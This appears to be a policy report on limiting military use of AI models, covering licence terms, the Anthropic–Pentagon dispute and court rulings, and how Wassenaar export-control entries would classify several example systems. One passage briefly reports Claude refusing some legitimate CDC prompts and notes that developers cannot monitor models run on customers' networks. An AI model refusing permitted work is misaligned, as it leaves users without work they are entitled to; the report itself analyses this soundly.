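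Developers who publish a model's weights can still restrict its use through licence terms. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 2 and later versions banned use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and espionage. Read literally, the ban covers an army hospital translating patient leaflets as well as a unit selecting targets, so it could block harmless uses as well as prevent harmful ones.

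Meta had little success enforcing the ban. Outsiders learned that ChatBIT was built on Llama only because its makers published a paper, which Reuters reported on more than four months later. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorized, but it could not switch ChatBIT off. ChatBIT was probably built on the first Llama, which Meta gave only to researchers it approved, but somebody posted the weights online about a week after Meta announced the model.

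Breaches are hard to detect when a model's weights are open. Users run the model on private machines, so the developer gets no record of questions or answers. Fine-tuning changes the weights and the style of the answers, so an outsider who sees only the output may not recognize the base model. On a classified network, an outsider would not see the output.

Developers have weak remedies even when they discover a breach. Meta's terms let it end the licence and require the user to delete the model, and they send disputes to courts in California. A Chinese military institute can ignore those courts, and an order against one user would not remove other people's copies. Copyright may not help either, because courts have not settled whether it protects model weights, which a training program generates automatically. A contract claim works only against someone who accepted the contract, and a person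 who got the file from a friend or a pirate site may never have done so.

DeepSeek's licence for V3, published in December 2024, banned military use "in any way". A month later the company released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use, and in 2025 it moved V3 to the same licence. Chinese military units were asking for DeepSeek tools by name in tenders during those months, and the change of terms made no visible difference to the tenders.

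Restrictions also get lost when people build one model from another. McFaul and Bresnick mention a Chinese army laboratory that sought sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025 for research using "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek trained further on R1's answers. If so, Meta's ban on military use still applied, though the laboratory might not have realized this from the model's name.

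Responsible AI licences, known as RAILs, are meant to prevent this kind of loss. They list prohibited uses and require anyone who passes on the model, or one derived from it, to include the same list. BLOOM, a language model that a large international group of researchers published in 2022, came with such a licence, as did the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's list covers exploiting minors, spreading false information to harm others and predicting whether people will commit crimes. It does not mention warfare, though a developer could add it. Passing on the terms informs later users of the restrictions but does not help the developer see what those users do.

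#### Meta's exception

On November 4, 2024, three days after the Reuters report on ChatBIT, Meta said it would let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. The contractors included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI, which announced Defense Llama the same day. Meta soon extended the permission to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 to several more allies and NATO.

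The ban on military use thus became a rule about which armed forces could use the model, replacing an end-use test with an end-user test. The episode also suggests that the original ban mainly constrained American contractors, who have lawyers and government customers and who waited for permission or asked for it. Researchers at Chinese military institutes used the model without permission. A licence restriction like this mainly binds people who would respect it, and those were not the people Meta was most worried about.

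#### The open-source objection

Many programmers oppose, on principle, licences that restrict how software is used. The Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative has maintained since 1998, sets the conditions a licence must meet for software to count as open source. The sixth condition forbids restricting use in any particular field, such as business or genetic research. The organization's stated reason was mainly to keep businesses from being excluded. Its definition of open-source AI, from October 2024, also requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose. By these standards, a model whose licence bans military use isn't open source, even if the developer publishes its weights.

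The rule is also practical, because programmers combine code from hundreds of projects, and if each project banned different uses, somebody would have to check every combination. ArduPilot's licence, the GNU General Public License, lets anyone run the program for any purpose and bars people who pass it on from adding restrictions. The project could not easily change this, because many contributors hold rights in the code and would have to agree.

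### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic has never published Claude's weights, so it had a better chance than Meta of setting limits on use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how it tried. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. By January 2026 the terms for Claude Gov allowed uses forbidden to ordinary customers, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

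In the fall of 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but these two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. On March 4, Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he thought they were "very close" on the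 latest contract draft.

#### What Anthropic could control

Keeping the weights private did not let Anthropic enforce its two limits, which the court called "purely contractual". On its commercial service, Anthropic runs Claude itself and has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. For the Pentagon, it only supplied the model, which the department or a contractor ran on systems Anthropic could not access. Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A safeguard in Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores.

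A closed model on a customer's classified network is therefore about as hard for its developer to monitor as a downloaded one. Unlike Meta, Anthropic knew who its customer was and could decline to supply the next version. It could also train a model to refuse requests, which works without monitoring. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude in 2025, the model refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to help fix this. But such refusals depend on the content of a request, and the model often can't tell whether a picture it is analysing will be used by a human analyst or an autonomous weapon.

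#### The courts

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On August 27, 2026, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The law in that case concerns an adversary who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. The judge held that openly insisting on contract terms does not fit that description, and noted that the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models.

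The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning. The majority held that a supplier can pose a supply-chain risk by manipulating a product to deny some of its functions, whatever its motive. They accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch, but reasoned that it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. On free speech, they found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views.

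Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the government's terms and being called a security threat.

The appeals court's ruling leaves the label under the 2018 law in force. In April the same court had refused to suspend the label during the case, after weighing the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided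 by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed several earlier rulings in favor of the executive.

#### Who should set the limits?

Amodei's case for limits rested partly on technical knowledge. He told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. An engine maker would likewise be expected to say what temperatures its engine can't withstand. His objection to mass surveillance was a political judgment. He argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law never anticipated, so allowing any "lawful" use would permit too much. Officials have more reason to say that a supplier shouldn't make that judgment.

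Michael's main argument was about authority and reliability. Elected leaders and the officers under them, not companies, answer for military decisions. He said that in December 2025 Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which made him wonder whether the company might cut the software off. Anthropic answered that it had no objection to that use and could not cut the software off. Still, a commander planning an operation has reason to want a tool whose supplier has no say in how it is used.

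The Pentagon could have met that need by buying from another company, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with. Nobody in the dispute denied its right to do so. The designation went further because it was also meant to keep Claude out of other contractors' military work. The government's conduct also weakens its claim that Anthropic was dangerous. Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* reports that the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in offensive cyber operations during the phase-out.

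The officials' position also depends on the law being an adequate substitute for a supplier's limits. For autonomous weapons, Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that can be interpreted broadly. Michael himself told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the policy "absolutely needs updating", according to Fudan University. Until it is updated, a contract that allows all lawful uses lets the department decide how much human judgment is appropriate.

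Customers can also get around one company's limits by going elsewhere. The Pentagon now has agreements with eight suppliers for its classified networks, so no single supplier's refusal would stop it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Breaking Defense in June 2026 that open-source models would match the abilities of Anthropic's newest models within a few months at most. An armed force that could download such a model would not need to negotiate over its use.

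## How do the Wassenaar lists separate military items from dual-use ones?

Meta's licence terms and Anthropic's contracts bound only the people who accepted them, whereas export controls are law. Many governments base their controls on two shared lists that already separate military items from civil items with military uses.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which maintains the lists, is named after the Dutch town where its founders agreed to it in December 1995. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names 42 participating states, including the United States, Russia, Ukraine and India but not China. The arrangement is not a treaty. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a guide from an American non-profit, says members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a change. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that the war in Ukraine is still affecting this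 work, though the members still agree on small updates. In 2025 they revised entries on lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic composites, among others. The chair's statement mentions no change on software or AI.

Listed items can still be exported, but the exporter has to apply for a licence, and an official then decides whether that particular sale may go ahead.

The lists have legal force only once a government writes them into its own law, and governments do this at different times and sometimes with changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) is still close to current law on software and technology. Ireland's military list of May 2026, in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Control of Exports (National Military Export Control List) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), has almost the same wording in those entries. The UK government's *UK Strategic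 Export Control List* (2025), which reflects the law on 16 December 2025, differs from the *Munitions List* in a few places that matter for AI.

### Purpose and performance

The Dual-Use List has nine categories, such as electronics, computers, and sensors and lasers, and mostly describes items by measurable performance. The Munitions List has 22 entries, numbered ML1 to ML22, and many of them depend on what the item is for. For example, ML15 covers cameras and image processing equipment "specially designed for military use". A camera that was not designed for military use may still be on the Dual-Use List if it performs well enough.

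The Munitions List also classifies some items by their features or capabilities. ML6 covers any off-road vehicle above 4.5 tonnes that drives both axles and has armour of a stated strength, whether an army or a mining company ordered it, but exempts vehicles for carrying money. ML13 covers armour plate that is "suitable for military use", which is a test of capability rather than purpose.

The aircraft entry, ML10, has an exception for some planes designed for military use. The main part of the entry does not cover such a plane if it is not a combat aircraft, carries no military fittings, and has a certificate for civil use from an aviation authority. A civil regulator can therefore help settle an aircraft's status, but the lists have no comparable exception for AI models.

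### "Specially designed" and "modified"

The lists put a term in double quotation marks when an annex defines it, and all other words have their dictionary meanings. "Specially designed" appears throughout without these marks, so it has no official definition.

In ordinary English, "specially designed for military use" could mean that the designers had only military use in mind, or that they shaped the item for military use even though civilians can use it too. The rest of the Munitions List favours the second, broader reading, because the drafters used other words when they meant "only". An exclusion for simple metal detectors applies to devices "limited by design solely" to that job, and a clause in ML22 covers technology needed "exclusively" for one purpose. The exception for certified aircraft also implies that a plane can be specially designed for military use and still have civil uses.

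Even the broader reading leaves open how much shaping is enough, so officials could reasonably disagree about a product with one military feature among fifty. Kolja Brockmann, who studies arms trade controls at SIPRI, reported in 2026 that some states interpret the phrase more strictly than others.

The Munitions List defines "modified" only for entry ML17, which covers miscellaneous equipment such as field generators, shipping containers and fuel cells. Under its technical note, a modification is a change that "provides a non-military item with military capabilities equivalent to" those of an item specially designed for military use. Repainting a commercial generator green would therefore not count, but hardening it until it performed like an army generator would.

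For ground vehicles, ML6 instead requires a modification to involve at least one component specially designed for military use, such as bulletproof tyres or a weapon mount. The software entry, ML21, doesn't define "modified", so the word has its ordinary meaning and almost any deliberate change could qualify. The UK list leaves out the ML17 definition of "modified", while Ireland's keeps it.

In the dictionary sense, fine-tuning a model always modifies it. If officials applied the ML17 definition to models, they would also have to compare the result with a purpose-built military model, and few are available for comparison. GPT-5 outscored the fine-tuned Salute-LLM on defence questions, so it would have the equivalent capability, but it would not count as modified because it had not been changed.

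### Which software is military

ML21 divides military software by function. The conditions vary from one part to the next, and the variations decide several of the AI cases.

| Entry | What the software does | Condition on its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ML21.a | Helps develop, produce, operate or maintain listed equipment, or develop or produce listed materials; also supports listed software | Specially designed or modified for that job |
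| ML21.b.1 | Models, simulates or evaluates weapon systems | Specially designed for military use and for that job |
| ML21.b.2 | Models or simulates military operations | Specially designed for military use and for that job |
| ML21.b.3 | Determines the effects of conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | None |
| ML21.b.4 | Supports command, communications, control and intelligence | Specially designed for military use and for that job |
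| ML21.b.5 | Conducts military offensive cyber operations | Specially designed or modified for that job |
| ML21.c | Lets unlisted equipment perform the military functions of listed equipment | Specially designed or modified for that job |
| ML21.d (UK only) | Anything else | Specially designed or modified for military use |

ML21.c covers software that lets ordinary equipment perform the functions of military equipment, such as a program that makes a commercial tablet work as an artillery computer. Once the tablet has the program installed, the exporter has to check the tablet itself against the entries for military equipment.

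ML21.b.1, b.2 and b.4 omit the words "or modified". The omission looks deliberate, since the drafters included those words in the neighbouring parts. Civil software later adapted for military use may therefore fall outside these three parts. The UK's extra entry, ML21.d, closes this gap for British exporters.

Documents that a model consults can fall under their own entry, ML17, which covers a "library". The annex defines this as a collection of technical information that may improve a system's performance when somebody refers to it. The library must be specially designed or modified for military use with listed equipment. Some retrieval systems fit this description. If an army connected a general model to a store of enemy radar data and built both into a command system, the store could count as military while the model's weights stayed off the list. A training dataset fits less well, because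 the finished model no longer refers to it.

### Are weights software or technology?

ML22 covers "technology", meaning specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The annex lists blueprints, formulae, models and manuals as examples. ML22 applies only if the technology is "required" for a listed item, and the annex limits "required" to the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for the item's controlled performance, characteristics or functions. A note to ML22 exempts published technology and basic research.

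The definition excludes general knowledge such as algebra, which a tank's designers need but which is not peculiarly responsible for anything a tank does. Technology that meets the test stays under control even when it also suits unlisted products. For example, if a method for steadying a tank's gun were peculiarly responsible for the gun's accuracy while the tank is moving, the method would still need a licence when a film company wanted it for cameras.

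Model weights do not clearly count as either software or technology. The UK defines software as programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions, whereas weights are numbers that a separate program multiplies with the input. Weights packaged with the code to run them look like software, but weights alone look more like information. The annex's examples include "models" alongside blueprints, diagrams and formulae, so the drafters probably had engineering models in mind. The UK's military list adds algorithms and source code to the examples and moves the source code of military software from ML21 to ML22. Brockmann thinks the definition of technology could conceivably include algorithms, training data and fully trained models.

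To classify a model as software, an official mainly needs to know what someone designed or modified it to do, but to classify it as technology, the official has to identify a listed item and show that the model is peculiarly responsible for that item's controlled performance. A language model tuned for general army staff work might satisfy the UK's ML21.d as software but not ML22 as technology, because no listed item depends on it.

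### Catch-all controls

Governments also require export licences for some unlisted items through catch-all controls, which are based on end use or end user. According to Brockmann, these controls apply to items intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery, or for a military end use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. In the UK, according to Global Sanctions, a website on sanctions law, exporters must apply for a licence if they are concerned about the intended end use or end user, or if somebody informs them of such concerns.

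Under this rule, a laboratory would therefore need a licence to send the weights of example A, the general language model, to a missile programme but not to a hospital. Unlike a list, which classifies an item once for everybody, a catch-all control has to be assessed for each transfer.

The military part of the rule, as Brockmann describes it, is narrow. It would not cover a general-purpose model that a Chinese army unit wanted for staff work, because the United Nations has no arms embargo on China. Governments can adopt wider rules of their own, and Brockmann suggests that states extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users.

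Catch-all controls also assume that the exporter can learn something about the recipient. A company that sells a model to one customer can ask questions and refuse the sale, but a developer who posts weights for anyone to download has no particular recipient to ask about at release.

### Looking for purpose in each stage of development

Brockmann proposes applying the terms "specially designed" and "required" to AI by looking for signs of a military purpose at each of the four stages of building a model. Developers define what the model should do, collect and prepare data, choose a learning method, and train the model to set its weights.

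Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that in most cases they would not count as "required", even if the finished model did. If a tank detector and a tumour detector were trained with the same general method, an official would reach the same conclusion about that method in both cases, so it gives little evidence of whether a model is military.

Raw pictures or text show little about anyone's plans, but prepared data shows more, because people select, label and package it according to what they want the model to do. Someone who has drawn boxes around 50,000 missile launchers probably has a military use in mind. Brockmann adds that many arms producers collect and label their own data or commission a private dataset, which makes a model's military purpose easier to establish.

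The learning method can add evidence when it includes classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. An official can then check whether the trained model has characteristics that help someone develop, produce or use a listed item. Brockmann also recommends examining the complete system to see whether the model lets it do something with a high potential for misuse, such as breaking the laws of war.

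This approach suits detectors better than language models, which Brockmann notes are an exception because developers pretrain them on unlabelled text. Fine-tuning data can fill some of the gap, since somebody also chooses what goes into a set of questions and answers about artillery. But an official would need to see that data, and developers who publish weights often keep it private.

Brockmann does not present the method as a substitute for the ordinary assessment of an export, and notes that some off-the-shelf models end up in military systems although nobody designed them for that use. Controlling every widely useful model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Enforcement is also hard because almost all transfers of models and data are electronic. Authorities may need digital forensic audits to prove a violation, and some companies and researchers do not realize that they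 are exporters.

Officials also lack agreed principles for deciding what to do once an item is classified. States have established rules against helping others acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. For conventional arms, the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty requires its parties to weigh the risk of serious violations of human rights and the laws of war. No treaty or common standard specifies which military uses of AI need special restrictions. Brockmann recommends that governments publish their interpretations of "required" and "specially designed or modified", and that they consider adding particular technologies, such as facial recognition, to the lists.

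### The general language model (A)

Example A does not belong on the Munitions List. Its developers built it to answer questions, translate and draft text for anyone, so it was not specially designed for military use, even on the broad reading. It would also fail the "required" test, since nothing in it is peculiarly responsible for what a weapon does. The Chinese tenders that specified DeepSeek would not change this, because a buyer's plans do not affect what the designers intended to make.

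When a model is built into a larger system, the list can cover the rest of the system without covering the model. Researchers at AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. Jamming equipment falls under ML11, and software specially designed to operate it falls under ML21.a. The agents and code that the researchers wrote for the jammer would meet that description, but Llama 2 would not.

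Two officials could disagree about a model that the integrators had adjusted. If a contractor tuned Llama 2 on a few thousand radar problems, one official might treat the whole tuned file as software modified to operate listed equipment, since ML21.a includes the word "modified". Another might license only the changes, because the rest is publicly available. The aircraft entry offers some support for the second view. When a civil plane has been converted to military use, a note to that entry limits control to the military components and the military equipment needed for the conversion, but ML21 has no such note.

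### The model tuned on military text (B)

Example B is the hardest to classify. The closest entry in the common lists is ML21.b.4, which covers command, communications, control and intelligence. An Irish official would have to find that the model was specially designed both for military use and for one of those functions. ChatBIT meets the second condition because its makers wanted a model for intelligence analysis. A model that answers soldiers' questions about first aid or spare parts probably does not.

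The annex's definition of an automated command and control system makes the boundary less clear because it includes preparing data to help commanders understand a situation and make decisions. One official could argue that this covers a chatbot that summarizes field reports. Another could reply that summarizing reports is office work, and that a word processor is not a command system just because an army uses it for the same reports.

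They could also disagree about whether the model's designers are the people who pretrained it, who had no military purpose, or the people who tuned it, who did. Because ML21.b.4 lacks the words "or modified", an official who reads it strictly would conclude that example B is a general model that somebody adapted, and is therefore outside the entry. Another could answer that the tuned model is a new product with its own name, data and purpose, and that the tuners are its designers. The amount of computing supports the strict reading, since pretraining ChatBIT's base probably took thousands of times as much as tuning it, but the tuners' declared aims support the other.

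If the tuners used LoRA, the result might depend on which file the exporter sent. The large file is example A, but the small file of extra matrices has no civil history, and its makers designed it for military use from the start.

A British official could skip most of this argument, because ML21.d in the UK list covers software modified for military use, whatever its function. The same file could therefore need a licence to leave the UK but not Ireland, though the two countries' other software entries are almost identically worded. The official would still have to decide whether a chatbot for army medics is for "military use" or is a medical tool whose users happen to be soldiers.

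### The vehicle detector (C)

Example C is the strongest case for control. ML5 covers equipment specially designed for military use in target acquisition, detection, recognition or identification. A detector that comes with such equipment is software specially designed to operate it, so it falls under ML21.a.

The published detector is only a file, though, and may have no connection with any listed equipment. In that case, the likely entry is ML21.c. If somebody trained the detector so that an ordinary drone camera and a laptop could find tanks for an army, it would enable unlisted equipment to do the job of target recognition equipment. The detector's categories would be good evidence of that aim, and under Brockmann's approach, the labelled training pictures would be further evidence.

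The objection is that people can build classifiers with the same categories for different purposes. Researchers train classifiers on the MSTAR radar images mostly to compare methods, and a journalist might want to count tanks in satellite pictures. One official could hold that a program that only recognizes military vehicles has a military design, whatever its developer intended. Another could hold that "specially designed" refers to the developer's purpose, and that a student's class project does not enable a drone to find targets. The second official could also argue that a detector that takes a minute to process one clear photograph does not perform the function of a military targeting system, which has to work quickly on poor images of moving vehicles.

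The exemption for basic research would not help most developers of such detectors, because it covers work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, not work with a specific practical aim such as finding tanks in photographs. It also does not apply to software, because the exemption is part of ML22.

### The hobby autopilot (D)

ArduPilot's developers wrote it for hobbyists, so example D was not specially designed for military use. It did enable small drones to attack Russian bombers, which sounds like ML21.c, but that entry applies to software specially designed or modified to have that effect. The public version was not, so the attack would not justify classifying it as military. If the SBU had changed the code to steer the drones into aircraft, its own version would be on the list.

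Officials could disagree about how to classify some features added to open-source projects. For example, a routine that lets a drone finish its route after losing its signal is useful to a rescue team flying behind a mountain and to an army facing radio jamming. If a contributor wrote the routine at a defence company's request, one official might call the new version modified for military use. Another might point out that the code would have been the same if a mountain rescue service had asked for it.

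An autopilot exporter who finds nothing on the Munitions List would still need to check the Dual-Use List, which covers some civil drones based on how long they can stay in the air.

### The coding model that finds flaws (E)

The relevant entry for example E is ML21.b.5, on military offensive cyber operations. Under an explanatory note, it covers software designed to damage or disrupt systems on the Munitions List, and tools for cyber reconnaissance and for commanding such operations. Another note excludes vulnerability reporting and incident response if they are limited to non-military defence.

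A model built for general programming falls outside the entry, even if it is very good at breaking into computers. The US National Security Agency has reportedly used Mythos in offensive cyber operations, but that does not show that Anthropic designed the model for them. Here, a design test excludes a model that a capability test might well include. The Dual-Use List has an entry for software that generates, controls or delivers intrusion tools, but that entry also depends on the words "specially designed or modified".

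Officials could still disagree about what the model's training shows. If the developer deliberately trained it on thousands of exercises in exploiting software flaws, a strict official might infer that it was designed for offense. The developer could reply that defenders need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real and to check a repair, and that nothing in the exercises was military. The word "military" in the entry refers to who conducts the operation, which an examiner cannot determine from the exercises or the weights.

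A similar problem arises if a military cyber unit asks the developer for a copy of the model that would not refuse its requests. One official could say that the developer had modified the model for military offensive operations, since that was the reason for the change. Another could say that the developer had only removed a restriction, because the model could already write the exploits. The ML17 definition of "modified" might support the first official, since the change would give the unit a capability it could not use before. But that definition does not apply to ML21, and a user with modest computing power could make the same change to published weights after the export.

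## Where has drawing the line by design failed?

Nobody has yet had to classify most of the five example systems for export, but officials have decades of experience with other products on the border between civil and military use. They have had to redraw the line several times because it obstructed useful civil work or let weapons makers buy what they needed.

### Encryption

Until 1996 the US Munitions List, which also covered tanks and missiles, included almost any product that could keep information secret. It classified these products by function, largely regardless of who had written the software or for whom. That was reasonable for most of the twentieth century, when armies, spies and diplomats did most of the world's serious encryption. The drafters exempted a few civil products, such as cash machines.

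By the mid-1990s, web browsers needed encryption to protect credit card numbers. To sell such software abroad without a separate export licence for each sale, a company generally had to limit its secret keys to 40 bits, so Netscape made one browser for Americans and one with weaker encryption for everyone else. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message from the weaker browser in eight days by trying keys on idle computers.

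In November 1996 President Clinton moved encryption to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, except for products made specifically for military use. Commerce then allowed exports of products with 56-bit keys by companies that promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to guess as a 40-bit one, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine. In January 2000 Commerce dropped the limit on key length for most retail products, subject to a one-time review.

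The old rule probably helped the National Security Agency read foreign messages for a few more years, but it also did damage that lasted after the rule ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-strength keys because programmers had never removed support for them.

Encryption still gets special treatment. The EU's dual-use list, set out in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), exempts software that anyone can buy in a shop, unless it is for information security. Mass-market encryption products have a separate exemption with its own conditions.

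The American entry failed because civil use outgrew military use and the law took years to follow. Civil use of general language models (example A) has already outgrown military use. The same may be happening now with the coding model (example E), since the people who defend networks need the same skills as the people who attack them. A government could set a numerical limit on the hacking skill of coding models, as it did with the length of encryption keys, but it would have to keep revising the limit, and no measure of hacking skill is as exact as key length. A weakened public version of the model would have the same problems as the 40-bit browser, and users could also retrain it.

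### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar states added entries aimed at companies such as Gamma Group and Hacking Team, which sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. They defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to evade a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and that takes or alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside. They listed the systems and software for generating, operating and delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself.

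The entry on technology caused most of the trouble. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually writes a small piece of code, called an exploit, to prove the flaw is real, and sends it to the program's maker with an explanation. Many exploits fit the definition of intrusion software because they get past a protection and make the program run instructions supplied from outside. The explanation then counts as technology for developing intrusion software, and sending it to a maker in another country is an export.

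On May 20, 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring a licence for such exports to every country except Canada, without most of the usual exceptions. Many security companies and researchers objected. Google warned that it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of export licences. Even explaining a flaw to a foreign colleague in an American office could have counted as an export. That summer the department promised to rewrite the proposal, and in March 2016 it said the United States would ask the other Wassenaar states to change the entries themselves.

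Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on the main changes to its intrusion software controls in December 2017. The controls on technology no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", so a researcher can report a flaw abroad and a company can get foreign help during an attack. The entries on tools now refer to the "command and control" of intrusion software instead of operating or communicating with it. The United States did not add the revised entries to its rules until October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement.

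The 2013 wording had some use, and part of the problem was how broadly the United States proposed to apply it. The EU adopted the same entries at the end of 2014 with much less protest, and in 2016 Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general permission to export. But a list of designs is a poor way to stop spyware, since a new product may not match any entry. In 2021 the EU added a catch-all control for unlisted cybersurveillance items. According to SIPRI, an exporter needs a licence if the authorities have warned that the item may be for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war.

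Since 2017, whether an exploit is controlled has often depended on the reason for sending it, since a legitimate exploit and a controlled one may have identical code. The 2017 change works for an email between a researcher and a software maker, but not for example E, because a developer who publishes a coding model is not disclosing a particular flaw or responding to a particular incident. Some users will do those things with the model, and others will use it to break into hospital computer systems.

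### Commercial satellites

In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying an American-built communications satellite crashed just after launch. Experts from the American satellite companies Loral and Hughes took part in a review of the failure, and a congressional committee later concluded that they had helped China improve its rockets, which share technology with its missiles. Congress responded by ordering all satellites and their parts back onto the US Munitions List from March 1999. The Clinton administration had moved commercial communications satellites off the list in 1996.

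The harm that worried Congress came from advice about rockets, and American law already required permission for that kind of help. The new rule covered satellites, including ones that relayed television, and parts that were hard to tell from ordinary electronics, even when the buyer was an ally. European manufacturers took advantage. Thales Alenia Space, for example, advertised a satellite with no parts on the American list, which Chinese rockets could launch without American permission. American companies lost market share over the following decade, though the rule can't account for all of the loss because Europe's industry was growing stronger anyway. In 2012, the Pentagon and the State Department issued a report recommending that many satellites come off the list.

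Officials could not correct the classification themselves because Congress had fixed it by statute. Congress gave that power back to the president in January 2013 but kept a ban on satellite exports to China. In 2014 most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list. The State Department kept those with particular military functions or performance above stated limits, such as satellites that photograph the ground through a telescope wider than 0.35 metres. It had raised that limit to 0.5 metres by January 2017, and the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (2024) proposed further additions and removals.

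A scandal about one transfer led Congress to class the whole satellite industry's products as weapons, and the correction took fifteen years. A similar scandal about AI, such as an enemy using a published model in a well-known attack, could have the same result. Narrow technical criteria fixed the satellite rule because some features of a satellite, such as the width of its telescope, directly affect what an army could do with it. A language model has few such features, and Ruiz and Sell's tests suggested that its number of parameters is a poor guide to its skill.

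### The American repair of "specially designed"

The satellite reform was part of a wider revision of US export rules. One aim was to settle the meaning of "specially designed", which the Wassenaar lists don't define. Under the old US rules, a bolt in a fighter aircraft could need the same kind of licence as the aircraft itself, because the bolt had been designed or modified for it.

The definition that took effect in October 2013 has two stages, which lawyers call "catch and release". The first catches an item if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the performance or function named in a list entry, or if it is a part, accessory or piece of software for use in or with a listed item. The second condition is so broad that it covers even bolts and paint.

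The second stage releases some of these parts, accessories and software. On the State Department's side, any one of five grounds is enough:

- the government has already ruled that the item belongs under Commerce's rules;
- it is a simple thing such as a screw, spring, wire or washer;
- it has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as something used in an unlisted product that is or was in production;
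- its makers developed it knowing that it would go into both listed and unlisted products;
- its makers developed it for general purposes, without a particular product or type of product in mind.

The last two grounds depend on what the makers knew, so an exporter has to show that knowledge with documents written during development, not with claims made later when a sale is at stake.

This is an improvement for parts. A pump that fits both a fighter and an airliner is exempt from the stricter rules, and the manufacturer can confirm that from its own files.

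#### Example B under the definition

Suppose somebody has tuned an open-weight model on doctrine manuals and field reports, and soldiers use it on office computers to look up supply rules. An American official would have to find a list entry that could cover the model before applying the definition. There probably isn't one, because the US list has no general entry for military software like the UK's ML21.d.

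If a contractor tunes the same model to run inside a command system that is on the list, the first stage catches it as software for use with a listed item. A model tuned to interpret intercepted radio traffic could be caught in the other way. An entry that the State Department (2026) has revised covers electronic systems "specially designed for intelligence purposes", and until August 2028 these include systems that "analyze and produce information from" the radio spectrum. If the tuning is what makes the model good at this, it has properties peculiarly responsible for the listed function.

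The contractor would then look for a release. The obvious unlisted equivalent is the original model, example A. It has the same form and fit, since it runs in the same program and on the same machines, but its performance differs. An official could treat a gain like Salute-LLM's nine points on defence questions as the whole reason the military version exists. The contractor could point to GPT-5, a civil product that scores even higher, but it is a different model that runs only on other companies' servers. The rule requires one product that matches in every respect, and neither model does.

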